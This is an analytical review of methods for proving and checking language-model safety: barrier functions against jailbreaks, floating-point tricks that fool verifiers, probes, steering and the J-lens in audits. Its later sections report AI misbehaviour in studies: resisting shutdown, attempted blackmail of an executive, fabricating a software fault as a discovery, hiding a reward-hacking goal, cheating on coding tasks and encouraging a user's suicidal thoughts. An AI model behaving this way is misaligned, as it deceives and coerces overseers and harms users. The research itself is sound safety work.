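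| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0 | 70 → 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 |

The barriers had been trained on the nine standard attack methods, though with different harmful requests. They had not been trained on the adaptive attack, which searched for prompts that beat the defence. It succeeded against Gemma more than half the time, so the 0% in the first column is an experimental result for particular attacks, not a proof. Stronger steering lowered the adaptive attack's success rate against Qwen to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 29%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

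*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows that a proof about internal states carries over to the real system only if the safe region excludes every internal state that any unsafe real state could produce. For a language model, this would require showing that harmful text never produces a vector in the safe region, which no finite collection of examples can do.

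Other researchers apply barriers to whole conversations, because an attacker can lead a model towards harmful content over several turns. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), today's moderation classifiers can't ensure that a conversation stays in a safe region from turn to turn. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu and colleagues (2026) learn a model of how conversations develop and a barrier function that filters out dangerous turns, which they say gives "invariant safety". *TRACE* (2026), which compares this method with its own, reports that the barrier was trained on four kinds of attack on GPT-3.5-turbo and then used to filter conversations with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Any invariance holds only for the learned model of conversations, and a real user can always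 write something that this learned model predicts badly.

A more recent proposal, *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), states that its guarantee holds only while the model stays in a region where certain conditions are true. Somebody has to check those conditions for each trained model, and the guarantee doesn't cover prompts that start outside the region.

### Real numbers and running code

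Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real arithmetic, but chips round their results, and the size of the rounding error can depend on the order of additions.

The memory unit's lowest possible next state, 0.723, is 0.016 above the lower edge of the invariant interval. With BF16 numbers and an accurate tanh function, rounding would lower that state by less than 0.004, so the proof still holds. If we allow inputs of up to 0.532, just below the limit of about 0.533 at which the attractor disappears, the interval still maps into itself in exact arithmetic, but the margin shrinks to about 0.0004. Rounding could then push the state out of the interval, and the proof would no longer cover the running program.

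*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports inputs that violate robustness claims a verifier had certified. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. For example, a network could use the sum $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as a hidden switch, because its exact value is 0.1 but rounding can make it 0. Such networks could mislead every verifier tested in the paper.

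Verifiers can allow for rounding by adding a margin to every calculation, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is an attempt to do this for Lipschitz bounds. Szász and colleagues argue that accounting for the arithmetic used in real deployments takes much more computing power. Still, this is a technical problem with a clear definition of success, and it is easier than defining harm.

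### What counts as harm?

For a classifier, "the label doesn't change" is a complete specification. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what readers could do with it and what they already know, so "the answer isn't harmful" is an incomplete specification. Melo and colleagues assume a judge and acknowledge that it would be the main difficulty in practice.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) replaces the definition of harm with an *oracle*, which labels each text as harmful or harmless. The oracle could be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The paper then bounds the probability $p$ that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

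One of their methods is sampling. If none of $n$ answers is harmful, then with 99% confidence

$$p \le 1 - 0.005^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 answers, the limit is about 0.53%, and about one such estimate in a hundred could be wrong.

Their other method searches for harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities the model gives them. It searches efficiently by pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with harm. The total is a proven lower limit on $p$ even if that direction is badly chosen, because it includes only answers that the oracle labels as harmful. But a lower limit can only prove that a model is at least that dangerous. A safety claim needs an upper limit, which here comes only from sampling.

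Both limits also depend on the oracle. Nazeri and colleagues assume that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever is written after it. This is reasonable for instructions for making a poison, but less so for an answer that quotes a fraudulent email and then explains how to recognise the fraud.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers provide quantitative safety guarantees. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

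They mainly argue that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous as critical infrastructure, which we already hold to high safety standards, and should therefore face standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety, instead of regulators or the public having to demonstrate danger. They also believe that research could plausibly deliver safety guarantees while keeping the systems competitive.

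The argument for the standard is good, but it doesn't show that anyone can meet it. The approach looks most promising where engineers already have good equations, for example when an AI controls the valves in a chemical plant. A world model for an AI that gives people advice would have to predict what they do with the advice. If the world model is wrong, a proof about it guarantees little about the real world.

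In a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped developing. He accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. But a general AI might rewrite itself, and he proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a system will still be safe after its next change. He argues that having another AI supervise the changes wouldn't help, because that AI would need checking too.

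As with Rice's theorem, the proof concerns a method that must give the right answer in every case. Developers could instead allow a change only if it comes with a proof of safety. This rule would block some safe changes because nobody had found a proof, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. He is right that some generality would be lost, but his theorems don't show how much. The checker also needn't be as capable as the AI that finds the proof. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633, for instance, is much easier than finding those factors.

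A more modest approach is to prove things about the ordinary software around a model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), from the company Ascendr, does this with Lean 4, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. For example, a bank could prove that its payment software rejects any transfer above £100 that an AI agent requests, whatever the agent writes. Nobody would need to understand the model or define harm in general. But the proof wouldn't stop the agent from persuading a customer to make the transfer himself.

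## Which description helps in finding and correcting unsafe behaviour?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model behaves safely, so developers look for unsafe behaviour before releasing a model, monitor it in use and correct what they find. Researchers disagree about whether to begin with a network's small parts or with large-scale patterns in its activity.

### The hope of a brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for beginning with a model's parts. He argues that asking a model questions is an unreliable way to detect deception, since a deceptive model could give reassuring answers. If researchers understood the mechanisms behind the answers, they could look for the deception itself. He hopes interpretability will become something like a brain scan, with a high probability of detecting tendencies to lie or seek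 power. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems reliably by 2027, but Amodei bet that a scan that works even on very advanced AI would take five to ten years.

Amodei's evidence was that researchers had begun to find both concepts and the steps that connect them. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. It had also traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. This is an algorithmic description because it gives a sequence of lookups. But Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

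Anthropic also ran a blind test in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result supports using these tools to find problems, but not to conclude that a model has none, because a team that finds a planted fault may still miss others.

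### Weather, molecules and rare cases

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reply that a neural network is a complex system, like the weather. Meteorologists work with large-scale quantities such as temperature and pressure rather than tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same.

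Part of their argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out some of what a model does. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte. If it captured everything the model does, developers could probably replace the model with a far smaller one. The explanation will tend to leave out rare cases, which is often where the risks are.

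Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. *Saliency maps* are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a decision, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They conclude that the returns on a decade of research have been close to zero.

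The compression argument is strong against claims to understand a whole model, which anyone would need to do to show that it has no unsafe behaviour. The argument is weaker against more limited uses, because it is possible to find a particular fault without explaining the whole model. It also applies to the proposed alternative, because a summary of large-scale patterns leaves out rare cases too.

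In *representation engineering*, researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that correlates with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and Hiscott support this approach by noting that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that overall organisation matters more than any one component.

Whether to study a network from the top down or the bottom up is a separate question from whether to describe it as an algorithm or a dynamical system. Representation engineering, a top-down method, works with quantities, but it usually measures a network's state without describing how that state changes. Reverse engineering, which works from the bottom up, can also lead to quantities, as when researchers found that a network adds numbers by combining angles. The success of a top-down method is therefore not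 necessarily evidence for a dynamical description.

### Partial understanding

Neel Nanda, who led that study of addition, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said he no longer expected researchers to understand models well enough to guarantee that one isn't deceptive. He said no other method would provide that guarantee either, and recommended combining several imperfect safeguards. His view partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott, who judge interpretability mainly by its most ambitious goal.

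Nanda speaks highly of *probes*, which are among the simplest tools available. A probe takes a vector of activations $h$ and calculates a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where researchers have fitted $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The probe raises an alarm if the score is above zero. It relies on a quantitative description, since only the position of $h$ along one direction matters. In his team's experiments, probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated methods did. Wiblin's summary gives an accuracy of 99.9%, even for requests whose wording had got past the model's usual refusals. Probes are also cheap enough to run on every request, while using a second language model as a monitor might cost a hundred times as much.

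Even this accuracy leaves many false alarms. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the probe misclassifies 0.1% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag about 100 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones, so something else has to check the alarms. A probe can also learn the wrong distinction. If all the harmful examples in its training data were long, it might partly measure length, and then fail on short harmful requests. A probe is most useful for claims about long-run behaviour, because it can check every step of a long task.

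Sometimes researchers can explain unsafe behaviour without examining activations. In one experiment, models disabled a shutdown while working on a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. When he told them that allowing the shutdown was more important, they stopped resisting. The explanation is a short series of steps in words, so it is closer to an algorithmic description than to a dynamical one. It applies only to this set-up and doesn't rule out resistance for other reasons.

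In a talk that December, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained that his team had given up complete reverse engineering in favour of problems where it can measure progress on current models. His main example was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognised when it was in a test. *Steering*, a simple method, reduced the problem more effectively than complex ones did. To steer a model, researchers usually calculate the difference between its average activations with and without some concept, then add a multiple of that difference while the model runs:

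$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ weakens the concept. If $\alpha$ is too large, the model's text deteriorates. The method assumes that one direction has roughly the same effect in every context, so researchers have to check this assumption on new kinds of prompt.

One objection to this change of aims is that nobody knows beforehand which basic research will be useful. The study of modular addition had no practical purpose, but it is still the best example of a well-tested mechanism. This is a good reason for some people to continue such work, but a developer deciding whether to release a model this month needs methods that already do better than the simple alternatives.

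### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

A mistaken description of a model can lead researchers to correct it in the wrong way. Nanda told Wiblin about an experiment in which researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change also affected related answers. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome. The researchers appeared to have replaced one entry in a table of facts.

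Later work found that if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome". Replacing an entry about the tower shouldn't affect a question about Obama. According to Nanda, the researchers had added a signal for Rome strong enough to drown out other information, including the original entry for Paris, which was still there. So the strength of the signal, which the algorithmic description leaves out, explains the error.

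The same problem affects attempts to remove a model's knowledge of how to build a weapon. Nanda thinks current methods mostly suppress such knowledge, and that anyone with full control of the model can undo the suppression quite easily. A claim that the knowledge is gone would then be false, even if the model never gives the instructions in ordinary tests.

### Words the model hasn't written

A more recent tool produces a list of words for any activation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$ it uses the matrix

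$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

which describes how a small change to a token's vector at position $t$ alters the final vectors at that position and later ones, $t' \ge t$. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts. When they multiply an activation by the matrix and convert the result into token scores, the top of the list contains words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The model may never write them.

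The J-lens uses both kinds of description. Its matrix describes small changes and their sizes, and its output is a list of separate words. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a sign that the network's activity may also become more discrete. When the evidence in a prompt was ambiguous, the early layers represented the ambiguity, but later layers quickly settled on one possibility.

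Anthropic has used the J-lens in audits of its models. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can learn from a company's email that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, and ran the altered model and the original 180 times each to compare them.

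| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the runs were independent, 180 runs without blackmail would put the blackmail rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to a model that can recognise the test, so the experiment undermines a safety claim that ordinary testing seemed to support. Still, the altered model attempted blackmail in only 7% of runs. Removing directions may also have damaged the model in other ways, so 7% isn't an estimate of what the original would do in a real company.

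In another case, from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a fault in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" when it wrote the word "add", before its own text contained any word connected with deception. In a more innocent case, from the audit of Opus 4.5, the model left some search results out of its answer. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model had recognised the results as an attempt to manipulate it.

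The researchers also compared the J-lens with the *logit lens*, a simpler method that converts an intermediate activation directly into token scores without using the averaged matrix. They used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score its answers, and to hide this aim. Even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", the J-lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words. The logit lens found neither word in this model, and the J-lens found neither in a normal model. The comparison is useful, but the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, while an auditor who doesn't know has to decide which of many words matter.

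Nanda reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In his part of the external commentary, he expects the J-lens to suggest hypotheses during audits, but also to give many false positives and miss important things. He points out that it finds *variables*, such as a concept the model is using, without showing how the model computes them. An auditor who wants the steps of that computation still needs something like attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt.

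The lens also misses some of the activity that determines what a model does. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French but continued to write in Spanish. Activity that the lens doesn't cover must still have determined the language it wrote in. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful habit could also depend on such activity. A worrying word in the lens's list is therefore a reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that the harmful behaviour is absent.

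### Keeping a model in character

Companies train chatbots to behave like a helpful assistant, but a model can take on other characters, especially in long conversations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) measured this change of character in three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They asked the models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate, and recorded the average activations for each. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's normal character minus the average for the roles. An activation's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its normal character.

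The researchers then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another AI model as the user. The tested models stayed close to their normal character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness.

This is a simple dynamical description, with one quantity that changes from turn to turn. It is less clear whether the quantity's current value affects its next one. Differences between the user's messages accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message. If so, "drift" is slightly misleading, because the model may be responding afresh to each message as the conversation becomes more intense.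 The comparison isn't conclusive, since successive messages in a conversation tend to resemble each other. Sending the same message after different conversation histories would be a better test.

They also describe the normal character as an attractor, because a model playing a criminal returned to it after a series of practical questions. But those questions were new inputs that called for ordinary help, so this result doesn't show that the model would have returned without them.

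To correct the drift, the researchers set a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position. If the minimum is 5, the formula adds $3v$ when the position is 2 and nothing when it is 7. Unlike ordinary steering, this does not affect the model when it is behaving normally.

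The correction reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in tests where a prompt asked the model to play a harmful character, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. With that reduction, an attack that worked 70% of the time would still work about 28% of the time. In a separate conversation, an uncorrected model encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the corrected one recognised that the user was in serious distress.

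Within each corrected layer, the position can't fall below the minimum, however long the conversation. Claims about long-run behaviour need this kind of guarantee, but it applies to the position, which is only loosely related to harm. Across role-playing prompts, the correlation between the position and later harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the normal character, though the demon gives more harmful answers.

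The researchers compared the corrected models only with uncorrected ones. Instructing the model to stay in character might work as well, and so might using a classifier to block harmful answers. The models didn't write out reasoning before answering, and none of them was among the most capable at the time. Real users may also say things that the simulated ones didn't.

### Watching structure form during training

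The methods above examine a model at one stage of its training. Researchers in *developmental interpretability* instead study training as a dynamical process, with the weights as its state, and look for moments when the network's structure changes abruptly.

The formula for the preference between solutions, $n\ell + \lambda\ln n$, shows why abrupt changes might occur. In the earlier example of a simple but harmful solution and a more accurate intended one, the odds are $e$ raised to the difference between the totals that the formula gives for each. These odds favour the harmful solution by about 19,000 to 1 with 8,000 training examples, but favour the intended one by about 2,700 to 1 with 10,000. So a modest increase in data can reverse the preference almost completely, at least in the idealised learning that the formula describes.

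Researchers can look for such changes by estimating the complexity $\lambda$ at different stages of training. The set of weights whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ has a size roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ measures how quickly this set shrinks as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. If a network has a single weight $w$ and its error is $w^2$, the weight must lie within $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ of zero, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the error is $w^4$, the weight only has to lie within $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ of zero, so $\lambda = 1/4$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, these distances are 0.01 and 0.1. In a large network, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the error rises. If $\lambda$ changes suddenly while the error hardly changes, the network may have reorganised internally.

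A change in $\lambda$ doesn't show what the new structure does, so it can't by itself distinguish a harmless improvement from a harmful one. An abrupt change in behaviour also doesn't always follow an abrupt change in structure, as the modular addition network showed. Nobody seems to have used a change in $\lambda$ to predict an unsafe behaviour before ordinary tests found it. At present, developers can use the method to decide when to look more closely, but it doesn't support any of the three kinds of safety claim.

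A comparison by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to an early warning, although it uses the J-lens and doesn't look for abrupt changes. They examined a model that was first trained on documents about cheating on programming tasks and then learned to cheat through trial and error. On 40 ordinary programming requests, they counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" near the top of the lens's list. A normal model had almost none. The altered model already had many after training on the documents, before the trial-and-error stage, and still had some after later safety training. On requests that didn't involve programming, the lens showed no such words at any stage.

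The early words may reflect only what the documents were about. In a proper test, researchers would apply the lens to several training runs without knowing which documents each model was trained on, and predict which models would later cheat.
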